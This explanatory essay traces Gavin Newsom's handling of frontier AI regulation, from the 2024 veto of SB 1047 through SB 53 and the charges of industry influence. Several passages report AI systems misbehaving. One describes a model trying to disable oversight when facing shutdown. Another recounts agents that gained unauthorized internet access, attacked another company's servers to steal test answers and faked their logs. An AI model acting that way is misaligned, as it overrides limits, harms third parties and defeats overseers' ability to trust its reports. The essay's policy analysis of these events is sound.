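# Gavin Newsom's approach to frontier AI regulation, 2023 to 2026

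## The 2024 veto of SB 1047

Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, became governor of California in January 2019. Between 2024 and 2026 he made three decisions on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. In September 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. A year later he signed SB 53, which is mainly a transparency law. In September 2026 he ordered work on emergency shutdown and outside verification, both of which SB 1047 had included. Whether and how far these decisions show a change of mind depends on why he vetoed SB 1047.

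Developers train a frontier model by running huge quantities of data through a program and adjusting its numerical parameters, called weights, until the output improves. The computation used in training can be measured and has tended to rise with models' capabilities, so legislators have used it as a legal test. A compute threshold imposes duties once a model's training exceeds a set number of operations.

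California's rules matter to these companies partly because so many of them are there. In 2024, Newsom said the state had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The rest want to do business there, and SB 1047 would have applied to them too. Axios' *California cements its role as the national testing ground for AI rules* (2026) described how the state usually legislates, companies change their practices to stay in its market, and a gridlocked Congress leaves regulation to the states. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) said California had already shaped national policy on carbon emissions and digital privacy. Brice (2024) judged in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that, with no federal law in place, SB 1047 would have set a de facto national standard.

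Once both houses of the Legislature pass a bill, the governor can sign it, veto it or let it become law without his signature (Fortune, 2024). The Legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, which the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) called unusual. The governor cannot rewrite the bill at that stage, so if he wants different duties or a different threshold, he has to ask for them while legislators can still amend the text.

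### The 2023 order and the remarks of 2024

On 6 September 2023, Newsom signed an executive order on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and other content. It gave instructions to state agencies but placed no safety duties on AI developers. The State of California's *Executive order* gave security bodies until March 2024 to analyse how generative AI might threaten the state's energy infrastructure, including through mass casualty events. They then had to give the governor a classified briefing and make recommendations on how to test and monitor AI systems and keep them "under effective human control". Other agencies had to report on beneficial uses and their risks, write purchasing guidelines and set up test environments for pilot projects. Newsom described his attitude as "neither frozen by the fears nor hypnotized by the upside" in the California Governor's Office's *Governor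 Newsom Signs Executive Order to Prepare California* (2023).

By spring 2024, with dozens of AI bills moving through the Legislature, Newsom was talking more about the risks of regulation. At a summit in San Francisco on 29 May, he said he did not want to "cede this space to other states or other countries". He then warned that "if we over-regulate, if we overindulge, if we chase the shiny object", California could end up in "a perilous position" (White, 2024, *Gavin Newsom warns against perils of over-regulating AI*). Asked directly about SB 1047 that month, he equivocated, according to KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*.

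He was more specific on 17 September, with the bill on his desk. At Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference, he said he wanted regulation that supported "risk-taking, but not recklessness". SB 1047 made that difficult, he said, because of its outsized impact and "the chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", meaning developers who publish their models for others to download and modify. Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024) quotes him as saying, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that." He said he was weighing demonstrable risks against hypothetical ones. TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024) quotes him as saying, "I can't solve for everything. What can we solve for?" He described some of the other AI bills awaiting his signature as "more surgical".

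### What the bill required

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. According to Bustamante, the Senate approved an early version 32 to 1 in May, Wiener amended it substantially in August on industry advice, and the final text then passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9.

The enrolled text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to a "covered model", meaning one whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Fine-tuning, or further training, of a covered model created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million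 in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The term also covered casualties or damage on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it, and other harms of comparable gravity.

Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", stopping both the training and every copy of the model under its own control. It also had to write and follow a safety and security protocol, describing its tests and the conditions under which it would shut a model down, and publish a redacted copy. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained.

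The bill also set duties that would last as long as the model was in use. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year, and a senior officer would sign an annual statement to the attorney general. The developer would have 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, if the incident demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

The attorney general could sue violators. The main civil penalty was up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for a later one. For a model at the $100 million floor, those maximums were $10 million and $30 million. The penalty applied only if a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains that an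 earlier draft had let the attorney general sue over negligent safety practices before any harm, and that Wiener dropped this at the request of the AI developer Anthropic. The final text still listed injunctions and damages as remedies, without repeating the condition about harm.

Under SB 1047, a state agency would have written regulations for approval by a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed five of the members. From 2027, the regulations would have had to update the compute thresholds every year.

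Most of that long list left the substance to the companies. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, summarized the list as having a safety policy, telling the public what it is and following it.

### Newsom's reasons and the replies

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his message to the State Senate, Newsom (2024) said the key question was whether to regulate by the cost and quantity of computation or to evaluate "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors".

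Compute is a proxy for danger, but the bill did not rely on it alone. The compute threshold settled only who had to carry out an assessment, and the assessment then dealt with the danger of the particular model. The choice between regulating by compute and regulating by danger was therefore less stark than Newsom made it. There is also a practical case for starting with the expensive models. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued that treating them differently keeps barriers low for startups and small businesses.

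Newsom also wanted rules that could adapt to "a technology still in its infancy". The bill's text gives this objection some support. The yearly updates covered the number of operations, but the statute fixed the minimum training cost at $100 million, adjusted only for inflation. The act would not have covered a dangerous new model that cost $20 million to train unless the Legislature amended the law.

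Newsom wrote that smaller, specialized models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous", and that a law confined to the largest models could therefore give the public "a false sense of security".

Supporters found this reason the hardest to believe, because if small models are dangerous too, the natural remedy is a wider bill. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained of criticisms "that the bill doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". He said he would have welcomed the governor's input while the bill could still be changed, and he told KQED's *California Blinks* that Newsom's office had not engaged with his as the bill went through the Legislature. Michael Cohen, another supporter quoted by Mowshowitz, said the state could have started with the big models and extended the law later. Mowshowitz thought a broader bill would have been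 more likely to be vetoed, and Piper attributed the whole decision to lobbying.

Newsom gave no evidence that SB 1047 would persuade people that the job was done, which can make a partial law worse than none. He had also just signed 17 AI bills that were each partial. His argument is stronger if it includes the end of his sentence, where he says the bill might also curtail innovation. On that reading, SB 1047 would have harmed innovation and still left much of the danger unaddressed. This is a coherent ground for a veto, and a rule based on risk could in principle cover more models while burdening most of them less. But the argument then depends mainly on the harm to innovation, which he had stressed at Dreamforce twelve days earlier and to which he gave only a few phrases in the message. His critics had good reason to doubt that narrow coverage was the deciding reason for the veto.

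Newsom also objected that SB 1047 did not consider whether a system is deployed in "high-risk environments", makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data, and that it would apply stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. A frontier model might only answer customer-service queries, while a small one handles medical records.

Mowshowitz replied that the bill concerned whether a model was safe to release and restricted no functions. After release, people can use a general-purpose model for almost any function, and a developer that has published the weights has no control over what people do with them. He also thought regulation by use would be more burdensome, since everyone who deployed AI would face a growing list of prohibitions, and he cited the policy writer Dean Ball as sharing that fear.

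Which side is right depends on the harm. With a biased hiring tool or a faulty medical system, most of the risk comes from the setting, so rules on deployment make sense. Some critics of SB 1047 wanted such rules. Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute told KQED that legislators had focused on existential risk and neglected discrimination. But SB 1047 addressed different harms, such as someone using a chatbot to help build a weapon. That person is not working in a regulated high-risk environment, and none of Newsom's three criteria would cover that case. His alternative therefore looks weaker than the bill as a way of preventing catastrophe.

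Newsom's remaining objection concerned evidence. He refused to "settle for a solution that is not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis", by which he seems to have meant a study of how AI capabilities are growing and what risks follow. Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", noting that leading researchers had helped to write it. Wiener's office listed Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, among its supporters. Such backing does not settle much, because other prominent researchers opposed the bill.

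A stronger reply is that SB 1047 would have required developers to test their models and keep the results, which could have been used for the kind of analysis Newsom wanted. He also cited the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a federal body then writing guidance on national security risks, as a model of the evidence-based approach. The bill would have required developers to consider the institute's guidance, and the state's own guidance and audit rules to be consistent with it.

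### What he conceded, and what he left out

Newsom rejected several of the opponents' arguments. He disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve, and agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". Safety protocols "must be adopted", he wrote, with "severe consequences for bad actors". He also accepted that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, whereas Representative Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, who opposed the bill, had argued that the matter belonged at the federal level. The remaining dispute was over the design and timing of a state law.

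Newsom's veto message does not mention liability, though much of the coverage presented SB 1047 as a liability bill. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, wrote that it would impose "a form of liability" on developers. Others did object on that ground. Anthropic secured the limit on lawsuits brought before any harm occurs. Y Combinator, which funds startups, promoted the claim that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Brookings judged that a misreading of a perjury clause, which Wiener later removed. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained of "severe penalties and enforcement actions", and Google and Meta said the testing requirements and their enforcement would discourage developers from sharing code. Newsom may have had lawsuits in mind when he used the phrase "chilling effect", but his reported remarks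 of May and September 2024 contain no objection to liability as such. His call for severe consequences is, if anything, evidence against such an objection.

### The opponents' best case

The open-source objection to SB 1047 is stronger than several other popular objections, which are wrong about the bill's final text. Small startups, for instance, had no duties under the bill unless they spent on the scale of the largest companies.

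By August, Wiener had made clear that the shutdown duty covered only models the developer still controlled, so publishing weights would not have broken that rule. But the safety protocol also had to address what other people might do to a model after release. Safeguards on published models are easy to remove. Brookings cites a case in which it took 45 minutes and less than $2.50. A company like Meta, which publishes the weights of expensive models, would have had to consider whether a jury might later find the release unreasonable, and might well have stopped publishing. Academics and small companies that build on such models would then have lost them, although the bill placed no direct duty on these users. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, said in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) that the wording would probably have had "the effect of shutting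 out players building on open source", including nonprofits and academics. Supporters can answer that if a model could help someone kill thousands of people, deterring its release is the purpose of the law. The disagreement is then over how likely such models are, which nobody could show conclusively in 2024.

The opponents' case is stronger because methods for testing frontier models are immature. Brookings, though largely defending the bill, accepted that these models' capabilities are hard to draw out fully and that best practices were still developing. "Reasonable care" is an old legal standard, but courts usually apply it by reference to settled practice, and frontier AI had little. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng had objected that the bill's requirements were unclear. In *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047*, Bailey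 (2024) defended the veto as a cautious approach that could lead to more pragmatic policy. Caution is probably also the most charitable explanation for Newsom's demand for evidence, though it supports a delay better than it supports his point about small models.

### The expert group

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that three people would help lead the state's work on "workable guardrails", beginning with the trajectory analysis he had found missing (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). They were Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing and data science at UC Berkeley. He also told the state's Office of Emergency Services to extend its risk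 assessments from energy to water and then communications.

Li had publicly opposed SB 1047. Courthouse News' *California governor holds 'fireside chat' about AI* reported that at the May summit, in a discussion Newsom moderated, she criticised a bill that would regulate AI by model size, a description that fits SB 1047. She said it might hurt smaller developers while protecting big technology companies. Mowshowitz took Li's appointment as a sign that the industry had got its way. Wiener said he looked forward to working with the group in the next session. The group delivered its final report in June 2025.

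## The 2025 report and the signing of SB 53

Li, Cuéllar and Chayes led what became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. The group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 comments on it and released the final version on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) offered legislators principles and the evidence behind them, but took no position on any particular bill.

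### What the working group found

Newsom had asked for an empirical analysis of where frontier models were heading. The report he received mostly reviewed existing research and earlier cases of regulation, and it was inconclusive about the models' trajectory. Experts disagreed on whether capabilities would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, and there was some evidence for each view. Harms such as scams, bias and privacy violations were well established, while the evidence on AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control was growing but still unclear.

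Some of that growth had come since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. In one experiment, OpenAI's o1 tried to disable its oversight mechanism 5 percent of the time when led to believe it faced shutdown. Models could also often detect that they were being tested, so evaluations might understate the danger. The group considered these effects benign for now. Much of the evidence came from the companies' own publications, which is a reason for outside checks.

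Because the forecasts disagreed, Bommasani and colleagues argued that legislators should count prediction as evidence without waiting for observed harm, just as nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would be destructive. They also pointed to industries that had hidden what they knew. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly called such projections uncertain, and tobacco companies did much the same with lung cancer. Some respondents to the draft thought the comparison unfair because AI companies already publish safety reports voluntarily. The group replied that it was not attributing the same motives to AI companies.

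This was awkward for the veto, since Newsom's own experts were telling him that policymaking must often go ahead under uncertainty.

### What it recommended

The group wanted developers to disclose more about their data, safety practices, security, testing and effects on society. It relied on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on what they made public. The average score was 34 percent for training data, 31 percent for how they reduce risks and 15 percent for the effects of their models in use.

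Developers cannot find every flaw themselves, so the group also recommended third-party assessment. Companies' terms of service often forbid safety research, and outside researchers who break them risk a ban or a lawsuit, so the group proposed a legal safe harbor for such work. It also pointed out that a company can take a dangerous step, such as releasing a model against its own safety policy, without breaking any law. It suggested that legislators consider protecting whistleblowers who report such steps, and discussed whether the protections should cover contractors.

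The group favoured mandatory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, with a narrow list of reportable events that agencies could later widen. It warned that underreporting is a problem even in mandatory systems in other fields.

The group partly supported Newsom on thresholds. Training compute is fairly easy to measure, and a developer can estimate it in advance. But algorithms become more efficient, developers increasingly spend computation on running models as well as training them, and compute is a poor guide to how people will use a model. The group concluded that compute thresholds "should not be used alone" and may work best as an easy initial filter. SB 1047 had used them in roughly this way. The group was also wary of thresholds based on company size, since small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build influential models, but it accepted such thresholds where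 the aim is to shield startups.

The report summed up its approach as "trust but verify". It argued that developers know most about their own models, so the state should use their expertise and require disclosure, but others must be able to check their claims. Wiener took up the phrase on 9 July 2025 in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, when he rewrote SB 53 around the report. In the signing announcement, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025), Li, Cuéllar and Chayes said in a joint statement that the law "moves us towards" the "trust but verify" principle. Newsom did not use the phrase in his remarks there, in his signing message or in his statement on the report's release.

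### What SB 53 requires

As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The most demanding duties apply only to large frontier developers.

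The law addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

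A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the company

- decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and what it does if they could;
- uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- protects unreleased model weights;
- responds to critical safety incidents;
- manages risks from its own internal use of its models.

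The framework must also cover governance, updates and the use of national and international standards. The company must review it every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, giving basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments, the results and how far outsiders were involved. Companies may redact trade secrets and security information but must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. Large developers also send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

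Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- access to, or theft or alteration of, model weights without authorization, if it leads to death or injury;
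- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

The whistleblower rules bar frontier developers from silencing or punishing employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel. But the rules protect only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticised late amendments for narrowing eligibility, including one that removed contractors.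 General California law still protects other employees who report legal violations, but not those who report dangers that break no law, which is the gap the working group had identified.

The maximum civil penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, and only from large frontier developers. An earlier version of the bill would have allowed $10 million, according to the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025).

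SB 53 also provides for a 14-member consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, but only once the state provides money for it. From 1 January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions of frontier models and their developers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that earlier drafts let the attorney general rewrite these definitions by regulation. Under the final text, only the Legislature can change them.

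### Two examples

Suppose a firm with $300 million in annual revenue spends $150 million on computing to train a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The model exceeds both of SB 1047's thresholds, so the vetoed bill would have applied in full. Under SB 53, the firm would be a frontier developer but not a "large frontier developer."

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Secure the model, prepare a full shutdown, write a safety protocol and publish a redacted copy | No safety plan |
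| At release | Assess the model, and withhold it if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | Publish the basic transparency report |
| Outside check | Annual audit from 2026 | None |
| Incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent |
| Maximum civil penalty | $15 million, then $45 million for a later violation | None |

The SB 1047 penalties would have required actual harm or an imminent threat. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to mislead anyone about catastrophic risk or to retaliate against a covered whistleblower, who can sue. But the developer does not have to publish a framework or any risk assessment until the year after its revenue passes $500 million, even if its model is as capable as a larger competitor's.

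Neither bill would cover a small model trained only on biological data, which might help someone design a pathogen, because training it would take far less than 10^26 operations and cost far less than $100 million. SB 53 would probably exclude such a model at any size, because the law applies only to models that are trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. SB 1047 had no such condition. The law Newsom signed is therefore narrower than the bill he vetoed in its coverage of the specialized models that he said might be as dangerous as large ones.

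### The law against the veto's reasons

The legislators acknowledged part of this gap in their findings, writing that models from smaller companies, or less advanced models, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then need further legislation. Newsom had objected in 2024 that a law covering only the largest models could create a false sense of security.

SB 53 does little more to address the other objections. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, and its duties are the same whether a hospital or a customer-service desk uses the model. Newsom had wanted rules that could adapt, and the Carnegie Endowment reported that critics of SB 1047 had warned its threshold could become obsolete. Yet SB 1047 would have required regulators to update the threshold annually, whereas SB 53 provides only for recommendations.

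The burden on developers did change. SB 53 has no shutdown duty, no mandatory audit and no ban on releasing a dangerous model. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but the Legislature dropped that requirement and other provisions in September 2025 to address opponents' concerns.

One can reasonably defend Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and his signing of SB 53 as consistent. A crude threshold does less damage when it only triggers disclosure than when it can stop a release, and the working group had approved of compute as a first filter. But this defence implies that the decisive objection to SB 1047 was how heavy its duties were, rather than which models it covered.

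In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), Newsom wrote that the working group had provided a "roadmap" for balancing innovation with public safety, and that the law would help the state respond to critical safety incidents. He did not mention SB 1047, compute thresholds or small models.

He gave more space to federal policy, writing that California could offer a blueprint for others, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal AI policy framework". He said the state should align with any future federal standards that were at least as protective, so that businesses did not face duplicate rules. SB 53 already lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule. The signing announcement was blunter, citing "the failure of the federal government to enact comprehensive, sensible AI policy". In June, the Governor of California's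 *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025) had attacked President Trump's attempt to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. This part of Newsom's reasoning was consistent with his veto message, in which he accepted that California might have to act alone.

### Objections and comparisons

Companies largely write their own standards under SB 53. The Assembly committee acknowledged in its analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. A developer could publish a vague framework and comply with it easily.

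John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute comparison of the laws of California, New York and Illinois, defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The argument has some merit. Before SB 53, a company could abandon a voluntary safety commitment without legal consequences, but a large developer now risks a penalty if it breaks its published framework and must publicly explain any change that weakens it. Singer and Phillips-Robins's *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (2025) likewise called the law a blueprint for transparency that generates evidence, though Singer was a lead writer of the report behind the law.

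SB 53 does little to verify compliance, which is a serious omission in a law built on "trust but verify". It requires a company to describe how it uses outside assessors, but it does not require an audit or tell any agency to inspect the company. The law firm Akerman noted that neither California nor New York yet has a clear mechanism for checking whether a developer follows its own framework.

Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring annual independent audits, due to begin in January 2028. Apart from the audits, the three states' laws are very similar in scope and substance, according to DLA Piper (2026). *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the auditors will check compliance with the company's own standards. Illinois therefore has not solved the problem of weak frameworks either. New York's legislators had passed a similar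 audit requirement, but later negotiations removed it.

The penalties are also small. For a company just above the revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual sales. Fines for several violations could add up, and bad publicity may matter more, but the fine alone would not deter a company with billions at stake. Illinois allows the same amount for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

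Critics of such laws worry about cost. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53, and three other business groups opposed it unless amended. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warned that an overly broad definition of frontier models burdens relatively benign ones. The working group had argued earlier that companies already produce much of the information for internal use, so publishing it costs them little. This argument is most convincing for large developers, but smaller ones have few duties under SB 53. The similarity of the three state laws should also limit duplication. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many companies to follow the strictest common standard everywhere.

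### The first year in force

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and faced a serious test that summer. Mission Local reported that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, gained unauthorized internet access during an internal cybersecurity test. About 700 of them joined an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, to try to steal the test answers. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

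OpenAI itself disclosed the attack. At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said it "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. This is unsurprising, because most of the reportable events require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and the September 2025 amendments deliberately limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm. The provision on deceptive models comes closest, given the faked logs. Its exception for tests designed to provoke deception does not obviously cover a cybersecurity test. The harder question, on which officials could reasonably disagree, is whether the episode showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk".

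Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. This is plausible because the bill required reporting of incidents that demonstrably increased risk, even if no one was hurt, though its application here would also have been arguable. The office's spokesperson replied that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is a fair general point, but an attack by hundreds of agents on another company is the kind of evidence the working group wanted governments to collect. SB 53 also did not cover incidents, disclosed later, in which Anthropic's and Meta's systems gained unauthorized access.

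Compliance with the rest of the law is hard to judge. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate the attack, but the groups agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Their report therefore could not show whether OpenAI had followed its own framework. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the attack.

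The state's first annual report on critical safety incidents, due in 2027, will be anonymized, so the public will not learn which models were involved (Johnson, 2025). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), co-written by several contributors to the 2025 report, still calls SB 53 a critical first step, but it urges California to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure the state receives enough information about serious incidents. Newsom's office answered the criticism by saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". In November 2026 it announced next steps on mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

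## Charges of industry influence and Newsom's replies

Newsom's critics say he vetoed SB 1047 because the technology industry opposed it, and signed SB 53 a year later because the industry found it acceptable. They argue that he needs the industry's tax revenue now and its donors for a presidential campaign in 2028, and that his stated reasons were not his real ones. Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California Action, which co-sponsored SB 1047, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) that the bill's failure demonstrated "the enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry". Catie Stewart, a consultant who once worked for Wiener, said in Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) that angering technology donors is "a scary thing" for someone considering a presidential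 run.

Newsom's worry about innovation probably mattered more to his veto than most of the reasons in his message. The companies shared that worry, but he had voiced it publicly for months. He would have acted in much the same way in September 2024 whether he was sincere or serving the industry, so the veto alone doesn't show which was true.

### Money and personal ties

More than half a dozen technology executives and investors each gave over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against the 2021 recall attempt, according to the Los Angeles Times. They included Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, Reed Hastings of Netflix and the investor Ron Conway. Newsom also has personal ties to the industry. Google's founders were on the guest list for his 2008 wedding. Marc Benioff, who interviewed him about AI regulation at Dreamforce while SB 1047 awaited the governor's decision, is godfather to Newsom's oldest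 child.

The recall donations came three years before SB 1047, so they were hardly payment for the veto. Conway, who fought the bill, had also supported Wiener, who wrote it. Such donations and friendships more plausibly lead to access and a sympathetic hearing, which are hard to document. Newsom's dislike of regulation also seems to predate the donations. He traces his interest in government partly to a city rule that made him install a mop sink in his carpeted wine shop.

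California officials can also ask companies to give to charities and public programs, and must disclose these "behested payments". Newsom solicited nearly $227 million in such payments during the pandemic, according to AP's *Tech companies spend millions on California political gifts*. Facebook gave nearly $27 million of it, mostly as gift cards for nursing home workers. CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026) reported that Facebook's parent company, Meta, made 34 payments totaling $1,245,000 in 2025 at the request of Newsom and other state officials. Newsom's spokesperson, Izzy Gardon, replied that such payments "do not influence the governor or any state decision-making".

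The Fair Political Practices Commission, the state's political watchdog, is more concerned about behested payments, which its *Stipulation, Decision, and Order* (2026) calls "a means by which donors may seek to gain favor". In it, Newsom agreed that he had reported 36 payments late, worth $5.5 million in total. All but two went to a foundation supporting firefighters and fire victims after the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025. Apple gave $250,000 and Amazon $200,000, but Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. The commission's enforcement staff proposed a penalty of $31,500, at a higher rate than before because Newsom had committed the same violation earlier. They found no evidence that he meant to conceal anything, and none of the money was for his personal benefit. The case provides little evidence about his AI policy.

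The state budget may matter more than any donor. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, told Politico that Newsom was unlikely to defy the industry behind "the most pronounced swings in personal income tax revenues". Two years later, *Artificial intelligence fears and profits play yin-and-yang roles in California politics* (Walters, 2026) described politicians who were getting tougher on AI while still relying on its stock proceeds. A governor worried about revenue would listen to the industry's warnings even without donations from it. Todd O'Boyle of the Chamber of Progress defended Newsom by saying that a healthy technology sector pays for the state's safety net.

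### The campaign against SB 1047

Google, Meta, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Anthropic gave it cautious support after winning amendments. Elon Musk also backed it, despite having called Wiener an "utter scumbag". The companies were also divided internally, and more than a hundred researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic supported the bill. So did many Hollywood actors and their union, whose goodwill California Democrats also want.

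Google and Facebook together spent nearly $800,000 on state lobbying in the first half of 2024, covering SB 1047 and dozens of other policies. Bloomberg Government's *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California* (2024) reports that Google alone spent $10.7 million from July to September, its highest quarterly total ever in the state. Google was also fighting AB 886, a bill to make platforms pay news outlets, so it is unclear how much of that total went toward SB 1047. OpenAI spent nearly $140,000 on state lobbying in all of 2024.

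The industry's access to Newsom is easier to show than its influence on him. Lovely's *Lies and deception* reports that Andreessen Horowitz hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist, and Politico found that opponents had hired lobbying firms whose principals had ties to him. Neither account establishes what the lobbyists told him or whether it changed his mind.

On 15 August 2024, eight California Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Zoe Lofgren, wrote to Newsom opposing the bill. The others were Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. They argued that methods for testing AI were "still in their infancy", and that the bill was skewed toward hypothetical existential risks while neglecting demonstrable ones such as deepfakes (Roll Call quotes the letter). Newsom drew the same contrast between demonstrable and hypothetical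 risks at Dreamforce a month later. He may have taken it from the letter, though by then it was a standard argument against the bill.

Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, then issued her own statement against SB 1047, citing the letter and a Fortune article by Fei-Fei Li. OpenAI's letter opposing the bill cited Pelosi and the other representatives. Lovely objects that Li's article was wrong about the shutdown duty. An error in one article could therefore seem more credible as more prominent people repeated it.

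The Guardian reported that Google was the largest donor to members of Congress who opposed the bill, giving them nearly $1 million in total. Pelosi's husband held between $16 million and $80 million in stocks and options in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Wiener wanted Pelosi's seat in Congress, and Politico reported that many people saw her intervention as an attempt to weaken him before a contest with her daughter.

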